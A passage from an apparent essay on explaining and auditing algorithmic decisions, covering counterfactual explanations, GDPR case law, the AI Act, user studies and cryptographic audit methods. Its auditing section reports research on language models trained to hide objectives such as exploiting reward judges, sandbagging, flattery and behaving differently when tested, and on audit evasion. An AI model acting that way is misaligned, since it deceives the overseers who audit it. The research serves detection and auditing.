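The programme was partly meant to save money, and a manager who only wanted to know next year's bills could defend predicting cost. The trouble came from using that prediction as a measure of need. The number of chronic conditions is an imperfect measure too, because a doctor has to diagnose them, and the count may understate how ill Black patients are if they see doctors less often. The study also relies on the health systems' assumption that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most from the programme.

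### Link uncertainty

The gap between cost and need is an example of what the philosopher Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, calls link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to what people use it to understand. In her view, link uncertainty does more to prevent understanding than the inability to see inside a model.

She illustrates this with a very transparent model, which the economist Thomas Schelling introduced in 1971 to study segregated neighbourhoods. He put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard to represent people of different races, and left some squares empty. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest empty square. By the time no coin needs to move, the board is segregated, although each coin needs only 30% of its neighbours to be of its own kind to stay where it is.

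Anyone can follow every move in Schelling's model of segregation, and the result is the same with coins on a checkerboard or on a computer. But the model shows only that mild preferences for similar neighbors could produce segregation. To explain why a real city is segregated, researchers need evidence that people there have such preferences and move because of them. If institutional racism had caused all the segregation, the model would be just as easy to follow but would explain none of it. Sullivan reports that evidence for the role of preferences came many years later and was limited.

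Sullivan also argues that people can learn from models with hidden workings. A climate scientist can use a program that computes factorials without knowing which of two standard methods it uses, because both give the same answer. She extends the point to neural networks, such as one that predicts diseases from patients' records more accurately than competing models, although its developers can't fully explain how. The evidence connecting such a network's predictions with the disease matters most.

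Her subject is scientific understanding, but the idea also applies well to justifying decisions. A hospital that uses predicted cost to choose patients relies on a link between cost and need. A complete description of the software would not be evidence for that link, just as a video of the coins would not be evidence about a city.

One objection is that people sometimes discover a bad link by looking inside a model, as they did with the pneumonia model. Testing it on more patients from the same hospitals would probably have confirmed the link, because patients with asthma really did survive more often there. Researchers found the fault because they could read what the model had learned. Creel similarly argues that transparency makes it easier to detect artifacts, which are results that come from a flaw in the system rather than from the world. She describes physicists at the Large Hadron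 Collider who worry about using neural networks to decide which particle collisions to keep. The detector registers 600 million collisions a second and discards all but about 100, so nobody could later examine what a faulty network had discarded.

This objection shows that access to a system's inner workings is often necessary, but not that it is enough. Readers recognized the model's treatment of asthma as a fault only because they knew how hospitals treat people with asthma. Someone without that knowledge could have taken the same line for a medical discovery. In the study of health costs, the researchers first found the gap by comparing scores with health records, which didn't require seeing how the algorithm worked. Knowing the algorithm's target then allowed them to identify the cause and test a remedy. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that outsiders who can't examine an algorithm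 can often document a disparity but have to guess at its mechanism.

Sullivan's later work leaves more room for access to a model's internals. She still considers opacity largely an external problem, but she now distinguishes a model's inner details from the high-level features it relies on, and holds that the features matter. The model's use of asthma would be such a feature, while the exact arithmetic would not. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, she adds that when mistakes would do more harm, people should demand both stronger outside validation and more transparency. Philosophers still debate how much scientists can learn from opaque models, and Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, re-examines Sullivan's comparison of them with simple models like Schelling's.

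### Written records of the reasons

If a system does not contain the reasons for its rules, its builders can write them down. Selbst and Barocas want such records to cover a project's aims and constraints, how these shaped the model, and how people use its output. A lender that wants to avoid losses might predict the chance of default, while one that wants the most profit might predict profit per applicant. One lender might automatically reject everyone whose predicted chance of default is above 50%, and another might have a loan officer review everyone between 40% and 60%. A predatory lender could use the same accurate predictions to find borrowers who would accept excessive interest rates, a practice that people can condemn without knowing anything about the model.

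Selbst and Barocas imagine a lender whose model uses social media data and rejects Black applicants more often. The applicants sue, and the court asks the lead engineer what social media has to do with repaying a loan. She can only say that the two are connected in the data. With proper records, she might be able to show that her team had tested the model without the social media data and found a larger racial gap. The records might instead show that the team knew of a more sensible measure but found it too expensive to collect. The court would still have to decide whether the expense was a good enough reason, because no record could settle that. The example is hypothetical and does not show that such records work in practice.

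The most direct record is a design rationale, in which the builders explain what they chose, what they rejected and why. Selbst and Barocas propose a public version, modelled on environmental impact statements, that would describe the likely effects of each option and let the public comment on a draft. A design rationale can show that a team considered an alternative if the team wrote it at the time. One written after a complaint may give reasons that played no part in the decision. Even an honest rationale is limited by what its writers know. The makers of the health-care algorithm could truthfully have written that costs are well measured and closely related to illness, and still have missed the difference between Black and white patients.

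A datasheet, a format that Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, explains why and how a dataset was collected, whom it covers and which uses are unsuitable. A good datasheet for insurance claims would warn that they record the care patients received, not the care they needed, the fact that mattered most in the health-care case. The people who assemble the data normally write the datasheet, but they may not know how other organisations produced the original entries. A datasheet also goes out of date if the data change, for example when insurers introduce new billing codes.

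Developers write model cards to describe a trained model's intended uses and test results. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, who proposed them in 2019, recommended separate results for different groups of people. These results can show that a model works badly for one group, but only if the test measures the right outcome. For the health-care algorithm, for example, a card comparing predicted with actual costs for Black and white patients would have been accurate and reassuring. The card's results might also not apply to a later version of the model or to a hospital with different patients.

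Some developers of language models also publish a specification of intended behaviour, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These documents often give reasons, so a reader can tell whether a puzzling refusal was a deliberate choice or a fault. They are not evidence that a model acts as intended, just as Air Canada's policy page was not evidence of what its chatbot told customers. The specification may also have changed since the company trained the model in question, so a reader needs to know which version applied.

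An accurate document can still leave out what a reader needs, as Davies and Bearman found with leading developers' published tests of chain of thought. Their finding does not show how complete the companies' documents are on training data or design choices.

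## What can be explained to users and people affected by decisions

Developers write datasheets and model cards mainly for people who build, buy or study AI systems. An applicant who is refused a loan usually wants to know why the lender refused her and not somebody else, what would have changed the outcome, and whether she can challenge the decision. A loan officer who sees the system's recommendation wants to know whether to follow it. The lender can often answer such questions without explaining the whole system, but it may have to choose among several true answers.

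### One refusal, several explanations

A contrastive explanation describes how the actual case differs from a comparison case, such as a neighbour whose loan was approved. A feature-based explanation describes how each input, such as income, contributed to the result. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the result.

Suppose a lender uses the formula

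score = 2 × income in tens of thousands of euros + 3 × years at current address − 4 × missed payments

and approves everyone who scores 10 or more. An applicant earns 30,000 euros, has lived at her address for one year and has missed one payment. Her score is 6 + 3 − 4 = 5, so the lender refuses.

Her neighbour earns the same and has also missed one payment, but he has lived in the building for three years, so he scores 11 and gets the loan. Compared with him, she failed because of her time at the address. A colleague earns 55,000 euros, otherwise matches her, and passes with a score of 10. Compared with the colleague, she failed because of her income. Both explanations are correct, but the lender may not know whom she had in mind and therefore which one answers her question.

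The simplest feature-based explanation lists the three parts of her score: 6 for income, 3 for her address and −4 for the missed payment. Income looks like her greatest strength. But many methods measure each input from a reference point, such as the average applicant:

contribution = weight × (her value − average value)

If the average applicant earns 40,000 euros, has lived at the same address for two years and has missed no payments, the average score is 14. The applicant scored 9 points below this. Her income accounts for 2 of those points, her time at her address for 3 and the missed payment for 4. Her income now counts against her, and the missed payment looks like the main reason for the refusal. But she would have scored 9 without the missed payment, and the lender would still have refused her.

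Counterfactuals avoid this confusion, because each one states an outcome that anyone with the formula can check.

| What changes | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 + 3 − 4 = 5 | Refused |
| Her income rises to 55,000 euros | 11 + 3 − 4 = 10 | Approved |
| She stays at the address for two more years | 6 + 9 − 4 = 11 | Approved |
| The missed payment disappears from her record | 6 + 3 − 0 = 9 | Refused |
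| The missed payment disappears and her income rises to 35,000 euros | 7 + 3 − 0 = 10 | Approved |
| Her income rises to 55,000 euros, but she moves house | 11 + 0 − 4 = 7 | Refused |

### Choosing a counterfactual

The lender could truthfully tell the applicant that she needed 25,000 euros more income, or that she needed two more years at her address. The formula does not determine which explanation is better. A program could search for the smallest change that leads to approval, but it would need a rule for comparing euros with years, and somebody would have to choose that rule.

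A sensible choice also depends on facts about the applicant that the lender may not have. Waiting two years may be more practical for most applicants, since few people can raise their income by more than 80%, but a tenant whose lease ends in June cannot wait that long.

Each counterfactual also assumes that everything else stays the same. If the applicant found a job at 55,000 euros in another city and moved there, her time at the address would fall to zero and her score would be 7. If she had been told only that she needed a higher income, a second refusal would surprise her. The lender might also change its formula before she applied again. A counterfactual describes a decision already made, but people can easily mistake it for a promise about the next one.

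The choice of counterfactual affects whether she can challenge the refusal. Suppose the missed payment belongs to another person with the same name. If the lender mentions only her income, she may never learn that the false entry exists. Correcting it would raise her score to 9, and she would then need only 5,000 euros more in income or, if the lender counts part-years, another four months at her address. A lender that wanted to avoid complaints could keep choosing the counterfactual about income, which sounds reasonable to most people, and never mention inputs that applicants might dispute.

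Neither explanation gives a reason why time at an address should count. To justify the rule, the lender would need evidence that people who move often are less likely to repay. Even then, the applicant could object that the rule is unfair to people who had to move, for example to escape a violent partner.

### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people some rights to an explanation. Under Article 15(1)(h), they can ask an organisation processing their data whether it makes automated decisions about them. If it does, they can obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. This right covers at least decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. If an organisation makes such a decision to enter into a contract or with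 the person's consent, Article 22(3) also entitles the person to have a human intervene, to give their view and to contest the decision.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided what counts as meaningful information. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet Austria told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight. The score it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

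An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had not explained enough, but the city authorities in Vienna declined to enforce that decision. CK challenged their refusal in another court, which asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert's list included the data about CK that the company had used, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

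The Court of Justice held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism worked and of its result in her case. The company had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough on its own, because an ordinary person could not readily understand it. By the same reasoning, an airline could not meet this duty by sending a customer the complete execution trace of its refund agent.

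The words "actually applied" exclude an explanation that is plausible but not faithful. The Court required the company to explain why the assessment behind the refusal differed from the favourable score it had sent CK. This standard is demanding for a neural network, because a company may not know whether its short explanation describes what the network did. The Court held that a system's complexity does not relieve the company of its duty to explain, but it did not set out how a company should show that an explanation is faithful.

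The Court of Justice also suggested that a national court might accept a counterfactual explanation, which tells the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. But the explanation must also let her understand which of her personal data the system used. In the loan example, a statement about income alone would probably not be enough, since the applicant would not learn that her address and the missed payment had also counted.

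### Weighing trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet Austria argued that it did not have to tell CK any more because its method was a trade secret. Austrian law supported this argument, as it generally excluded access when access would endanger a business secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or data about other people, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

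The company therefore cannot decide the matter alone. An official could examine the whole formula and check the explanation against it, while the applicant receives only the explanation. This is a reasonable compromise, although the applicant has to trust the official's check, and the official needs enough expertise to do it.

Counterfactuals are less protective of secrets than they may appear. Suppose the lender counts part-years and tells the applicant that she needed exactly 25,000 euros more income or exactly 20 more months at her address. Both changes close the same gap of 5 points:

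2 × 2.5 = 3 × (20/12) = 5

An applicant who is told exactly which changes would have led to approval can work out parts of the lender's formula without seeing it, for example that one year at an address counts as much as 15,000 euros of income. With enough of these exact counterfactuals, competitors could reconstruct a simple scoring rule. A lender can reduce the risk by rounding the figures, but rounding also makes the explanation less useful to the applicant.

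### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR provisions may not apply when a person takes part in the decision. If a loan officer considers the score along with other documents and then refuses the loan, the lender can argue that the decision was not solely automated. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers many of these cases by entitling people to an explanation from the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system (here, the lender).

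The European Commission's *Article 86* requires the deployer to explain clearly what role the system played in the decision-making procedure and what the main elements of the decision were. This right to an explanation applies when the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, has legal or similarly significant effects, and is considered by the person affected to harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as the leasing industry association Leaseurope notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). An airline's refund system is not on the Annex III list.

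Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general application date, although this is less clear than it should be. A week before that date, an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. Under the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III will now apply to systems listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027. The wording of the postponement does not mention Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. The law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, also reads the Omnibus as leaving the dates of other obligations unchanged.

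A lender could still argue that nobody can use the right to an explanation yet. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, which does not apply until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which is not part of Chapter III.

For high-risk systems already on the market before the Chapter III rules apply, Article 111(2) says the Act binds operators only if the design later changes significantly. Read literally, this would exempt a lender that bought a scoring system in 2025 and never had it redesigned. Systems used by public authorities fall under a separate rule and must comply by 2 August 2030. Until these questions have clear answers, an applicant refused by a fully automated system can rely more safely on the GDPR than on the Act.

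### Whether seeing inside a model improves decisions

A legal right to an explanation matters more if people can use the explanation they receive. Most experiments have studied users rather than people affected by decisions. These experiments test whether an explanation helps users follow a system's correct advice and reject its incorrect advice.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people. The participants estimated the prices of flats on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a statistical model. Some used a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others used one with eight. Some could see the number by which the model multiplied each input, and others saw only its prediction. Everyone saw the same predictions for nearly all the flats, so any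 difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After practising on ten flats, the participants with a model guessed its prediction for a new flat, saw the actual prediction and then estimated the price themselves. People who could see inside the two-input model were clearly the best at guessing its predictions, so in this sense they understood it better.

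This understanding did not lead them to use the model better. On ordinary flats, participants would have done better on average by copying the model than by adjusting its predictions. But those who could see inside the simple model followed its predictions no more closely than those who used the eight-input model without seeing inside it. They reported slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

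The last flat in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom and did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so its price was far too high. Participants who could see these numbers stayed closer to the inflated price than those who saw only the prediction, although they might have been expected to spot the problem. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

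In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw any model, and then had a chance to revise their estimates. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

If someone first guesses 800,000 dollars, sees a prediction of 1.2 million and settles on 1 million, they have moved halfway to the prediction, so their weight of advice is 0.5. Weight of advice did not differ significantly between people who could see inside the simple model and people who used the larger model without seeing inside it. This time, seeing inside the model also made no measurable difference to how well people corrected its mistakes.

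Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the visible numbers had distracted people from the flat's odd layout, and that looking at the flat first, without a model, had prevented this. They tested this on another 800 people by showing some of them a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the warning, people who could see inside the model again corrected it less than people who could not. With the warning, both groups corrected it more, and the difference between them was no longer significant.

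The results do not show that transparency is harmful in general, because the participants were ordinary people recruited online who used one kind of model for a short task. A professional valuer would probably have noticed the flat with three bathrooms, which the researchers had invented. The researchers also point out that they used the model's visible weights to design such a flat, which would have been harder with a hidden model. Access to the weights helped them look for errors in advance, even though it hindered participants pricing one flat after another.

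### Explanations that a language model writes

A language model can turn a prediction into a fluent paragraph, which is easier to read than a row of numbers. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether such paragraphs help. They asked 320 people to predict either whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right roughly 67% to 76% of the time, depending on the task and the prompt. A quarter of the participants saw only this, while the others also saw an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language.

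The explanations did not significantly change how often participants were right, but they made participants follow GPT-4o more often, both when its prediction was correct and when it was wrong. They had this effect even though participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. An exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive texts may have slowed participants down and made them worse at telling good predictions from bad ones.

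In the persuasive version, the prompt instructed GPT-4o to make its decision first and then explain it. The explanation therefore could not have contributed to the decision, and the study did not test whether it was faithful.

Confidence can rise even when accuracy does not. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered hard questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer, and finally saw its explanation. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the answer and 48.8% after the explanation, while their confidence went up. The researchers had told them that the system was right about 76% of the time, so they would probably have scored higher by copying it. Judging from the published statistics, the study had only about 27 participants, so it is weaker evidence than the larger experiments.

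*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations slightly increased appropriate reliance, meaning that people accept advice when it is right and override it when it is wrong. The increase was 2.1 percentage points when the system gave one combined recommendation and 3.8 points when it split its advice by type of data. But there was no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. If a system is usually right, anything that makes people follow it a little more often will improve the overall figure. However, the explanations did not measurably reduce how often people overrode wrong advice.

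These results fit earlier research cited by Marusich and colleagues, in which lists of rules or important features typically did not improve people's decisions more than the prediction alone did. They also describe a 2025 study by Martens and colleagues in which written accounts of a model's calculations greatly improved people's understanding of its reasoning but did not change how often they agreed with the model. Understanding a system and knowing when to trust it seem to be separate skills, and explanations have helped more with understanding.

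Some explanations help people catch mistakes. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of AI advice in tutoring, cites research in which causal explanations helped people recognise when a system was wrong. People also became more likely to question a decision when a visual explanation and a written one conflicted. These explanations gave people something to check the decision against, which a persuasive paragraph may not do.

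None of these experiments tested whether explanations help people contest a decision, which is the purpose the Court of Justice gave the right to an explanation. A rejected applicant has to notice one false entry or questionable rule in her own case, rather than judge a long series of predictions, and she knows far more about that case than a participant knows about a stranger's flat. An explanation that barely improves a loan officer's accuracy might therefore still be useful to her.

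### Which limits can be reduced

Some explanations are incomplete because the model is too complex to describe fully in a short account. A lender can avoid part of this problem by choosing a simpler model, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite evidence that simple models can be as accurate as complex ones. The lender can also answer a narrower question with a counterfactual, which it finds by running the model again with different inputs. This works even with a network that nobody can read. An agent's answers may vary between runs, so the lender would have to run each set of inputs several times.

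An explanation short enough to read leaves out information, even when the model is simple. Telling the applicant that she needed 25,000 euros more income doesn't tell her how moving house would affect the decision. A lender could let her find out through an online form that runs the real model on the values she enters. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's details until a user asks for them, which would keep the first explanation simple. Some loss is unavoidable, because a complete account would be the kind of step-by-step description that the Court found unsuitable.

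Secrecy has a different cause. Somebody has the information and chooses not to share it. Legislators and courts can change this directly, and the procedure in CK's case is one way to do so without publishing everything. A lender may also lack information because its supplier withholds it. If the lender rents a language model and receives only a summary of the model's reasoning, it cannot give the original reasoning to an applicant or a court.

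An accurate explanation can also fail because the reader lacks the knowledge to use it. *AI Knows Best?* cites a finding that non-experts are more likely to rely too much on AI because they are less able to judge whether it is right. Adding detail may make this worse, as it apparently did with the flats. A warning about the unusual layout worked better there. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest asking users for their own estimate before they see the model's. Someone affected by a decision can take the explanation to a lawyer or debt adviser, which works best if the lender provides a fuller version along with the short one.

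Some of what the applicant may need to know is outside the system, such as whether the missed payment was really hers, whether people who stay at one address are more likely to repay, and whether it is fair to count this against her. A better explanation of the formula would not answer these questions. The lender would have to check the bank's records, study its past loans and defend its choice of rule. The right to human intervention can help, but only if the reviewer has the authority to look at new evidence and change the result, because entering the same data into the same formula will give a score of 5 again.

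## Auditing a system that cannot be fully explained

A rejected loan applicant can check the data in her own case, but she can't see whether the lender used the same formula for everyone else. If an employee had deleted his friends' missed payments from the records, the explanation she received would still be correct. To discover the favouritism, someone would need the authority to examine many decisions, and evidence that the lender could not have rewritten. A system is auditable if an authorised outsider can check claims about it against such evidence.

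An auditor can test a stated claim about a system without understanding every step inside it. A tax inspector, for example, can buy a coffee and check whether the café recorded the sale without knowing how the till works. A system can therefore be easy to explain but hard to audit, or the reverse. MYCIN explained its advice well, but a hospital that kept no protected copy of MYCIN's rules could not have proved later which version it had used on a given date. Nobody can work out a lending policy by reading the weights of a large neural network, but an auditor can establish that a lender used the same weights for every applicant.

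The evidence an auditor needs depends on the claim.

| Claim | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The approved version is the one that ran | A fingerprint of the approved files, held by an outsider, and a matching one from the machine that made the decisions | The machine may report a false fingerprint |
| The company applied one rule to everyone | A record of the rule from before the decisions, and a proof or rerun for each decision | The rule may be bad, or the inputs false |
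| The agent stayed within its permissions | The list of permissions, and a record of every tool call that the agent could not edit | The agent may have acted through a channel that nobody logged |
| The model lacks a particular hidden objective | Many tests of its behaviour, and perhaps its activations and training data | The auditor may have missed the objective |

Good records can largely settle the claims about versions, rules and permissions, because those claims are about what happened. A claim about a hidden objective is also about what the model would do in situations nobody has tested.

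### Proving that everyone faced the same rule

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that publishing a decision rule is often undesirable and would not show that an organisation applies it fairly. For example, taxpayers who knew which entries trigger an audit could avoid them, and a tax office might publish one rule and use another.

"Accountable Algorithms" proposes proving procedural regularity as an alternative to full transparency. Procedural regularity means that an organisation applies the same rule, announced in advance, to every case. The organisation must record the rule before it knows whom the decisions will affect, and anyone with the rule and the inputs must be able to reproduce each decision. If the rule involves chance, nobody with an interest in the outcome may control the random choices.

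A lender would begin with a cryptographic commitment, the digital equivalent of a document in a sealed envelope. It combines its formula with a random secret key, computes a short code from the two, and publishes the code on a known date:

A = Commit(formula, key₁)

Nobody can work out the formula from A. The lender can't swap the formula later either, because it is practically impossible to find a different formula and key that match the same code. For each applicant, the lender then publishes two more commitments:

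B = Commit(applicant's data, key₂)

C = Commit(decision, key₃)

The random key is especially important for C. There are only two possible decisions, so without a key anyone could compute the codes for "approved" and "refused" and see which one matched.

The three codes do not yet show that their contents belong together, so the lender also publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces people that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a common illustration, a colour-blind person thinks a red ball and a green ball are identical. She hides the balls behind her back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Her friend then says whether she swapped them. After 20 correct answers in a row, she is convinced that the balls differ, because a friend who was guessing would have only a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of getting them all right. She still doesn't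 know which ball is red.

In the lender's case, the proof shows that the contents of the three envelopes satisfy

formula(data) = decision

For the applicant who scored 5, B would contain her data and C would contain the refusal. The public would see only the codes and the proof. Since every applicant's proof refers to the same A, the public would know that the lender had used one formula for all of them. If the applicant sued, a court could order the lender to hand over the formula and the keys, and could then check them against the codes. If the lender claimed to have lost a key, the court could assume that the contents of that envelope would have hurt the lender's case.

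Kroll and colleagues point out that random choices also let a dishonest operator cheat by rerunning a program until it produces the result he wants. An airline could run its refund agent five times and keep the single refusal, and the trace of that run would look normal. To prevent this, the software can derive all its random choices from one starting number, the seed. The airline could form the seed by combining a number it committed to in advance with one from the customer and one from a trusted third party, so that it could not choose the seed alone. An auditor could then repeat the run if the other conditions for exact replay were met.

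Kroll and colleagues stress that procedural regularity does not show that a rule is good. If the formula refused everyone who had moved house in the past year, the lender could still prove that it had applied this rule to every applicant. The proof also wouldn't show that the missed payment was hers, although the lender could give her the key to B so that she could check the entry.

A proof can establish some properties of the rule itself, for example that changing an applicant's gender would not change their credit score. But the health-care algorithm that used cost to measure need would have passed the equivalent test for race while still underestimating Black patients' needs.

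Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can be inefficient for some applications. A proof about a formula with three terms takes little computation, but one about a language model with billions of weights takes far more. An auditor with a duty of confidentiality could instead rerun a random sample of decisions on the committed version, which would take less computation.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

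In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice published a proof that no auditing procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it obeys a given rule. His theorem covers every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, and it holds even if the procedure can both read the code and run it.

The proof rests on a result by Alan Turing, who showed that no program can always determine whether another program will finish or run for ever. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for the rule "never approve a refund above 500 euros". For any program P, one can write a new program that runs P with its output switched off and then approves a refund of 600 euros. The new program breaks the rule exactly when P finishes. The checker could therefore determine whether P finishes, and since P could be any program, this contradicts Turing's result.

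Despite the theorem, it is still possible to prove things about a particular program. Researchers have verified entire operating systems, and Kroll and colleagues note that checking is much easier when programmers design the software to be checked. If the airline sends every payment through a few lines of code that reject amounts above 500 euros, an auditor can verify those lines without predicting which payments the agent will request.

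The main obstacle to auditing a neural network is the number of possible inputs, not Rice's theorem. A network with a fixed number of layers always finishes computing its next token, so if the length of the input is limited, someone could in principle test every input. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different prompts of only ten tokens. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of them, and two nearly identical prompts may get different answers. Rice's theorem applies more directly to an agent that can keep writing and running programs without a fixed limit.

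### How much access an auditor needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, auditors can only send the system queries and read its outputs. White-box access adds the weights and activations, so auditors can search for weaknesses more effectively, study how the model works and retrain it to see what it might do. Outside-the-box access covers the training data and methods, documents, deployment details and the results of the company's own tests. The paper argues that auditors of leading systems have relied mainly on black-box access, and that the other two kinds allow much more scrutiny.

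*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum, because such access provides concrete evidence about the particular system being audited. It warns that very broad access could expose a company's secrets or help attackers. The paper overstates the reliability of black-box audits when it claims that their results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system would behave in practice. Volkswagen designed its engine software to defeat emissions tests, and a company could similarly show auditors a better-behaved model than the one its customers use. Comparing the two models' fingerprints would expose a swap, but not a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

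In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could find an objective planted in a model. They trained a language model to seek high scores from the automated judges used in training, even by exploiting the judges' flaws, and to conceal this. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it, but four teams are too few to show why three succeeded and one failed. In another 2025 exercise, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

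Human teams cannot repeat such a search once they know the answer, so AuditBench uses an AI investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of every run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

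The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a second model to write many different openings, which the target continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. This sometimes revealed what the target had learned to hide in conversation.

Tools that read or altered activations helped less, and their value depended on how the researchers had trained the target. They helped most on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and received the stronger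 training, no tool of any kind improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

One hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation that appeared only when the conversation turned to specific laws. In one group of models, chat alone revealed it in 1 of 16 runs, sparse autoencoders in 8, and the best black-box tools in 15. Other models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the internal tools helped expose this behaviour, but a black-box tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation did so in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

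Some failures were the investigator's fault. When it examined a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder revealed features for the format of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more skilled investigator might have learned more from the same evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues also caution that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own, and that their main results come from a single base model.

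The benchmark is therefore weak evidence against white-box access, and it did not test access to training data. It does show that access to a model's internals adds little if the investigator can't turn the tools' results into the right hypothesis. The most successful black-box tools also required more access than customers normally get, since a chat window doesn't let them switch off the chat format or write the user's turn in the model's place.

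### Whether accountability requires seeing inside

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford question the assumption that people who can see a system can also understand and govern it. They list ten limitations of transparency and argue that transparency is inadequate for governing algorithmic systems. For example, an airline could publish every execution trace from its refund agent and still leave customers with no practical way to search the traces and nobody to complain to.

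Kroll (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that people give up too easily when a system's mechanism is hard to follow. Somebody still decided that the system was fit for a purpose, and an auditor can ask what that purpose was, what evidence showed that the system served it, and why the designers chose this approach over others. Suppose a lending model learns that well-dressed borrowers repay more often. Nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, so reviewers should reject the model, however well they can explain its calculations. Kroll calls it malpractice rather than inscrutability when designers never considered whether their system was adequate.

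Asking what a system is for and whether it suits that purpose is a good way to expose neglect. It is less useful when the designers give an honest answer that is wrong, as the makers of the health-care algorithm might have done. Kroll's argument is also harder to apply to general-purpose models, because their developers can't foresee every use. The airline that chose such a model for refunds may know little about how the developer trained it, but the airline can at least say how it tested the model on refund cases.

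*Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) argues that someone is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable system produced it, meaning a system whose outputs are true or scientifically valid most of the time. Under this account, called computational reliabilism, nobody has to trace the computation. The evidence for reliability comes from the algorithm's technical performance, the scientific practice around it, and the ways research communities come to accept a method as reliable.

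An accurate system can still be unreliable. Durán discusses a neural network from 2016 that sorted more than 1,850 ID photographs into criminals and non-criminals with about 95% accuracy. When its makers, Wu and Zhang, retrained it with random labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original result was not due to overfitting. The network looked reliable by most technical standards, but it is unreliable under computational reliabilism. Developers can achieve high accuracy through their choice of data and settings, and even Ptolemy's model of the planets made accurate predictions while misrepresenting how the planets move.

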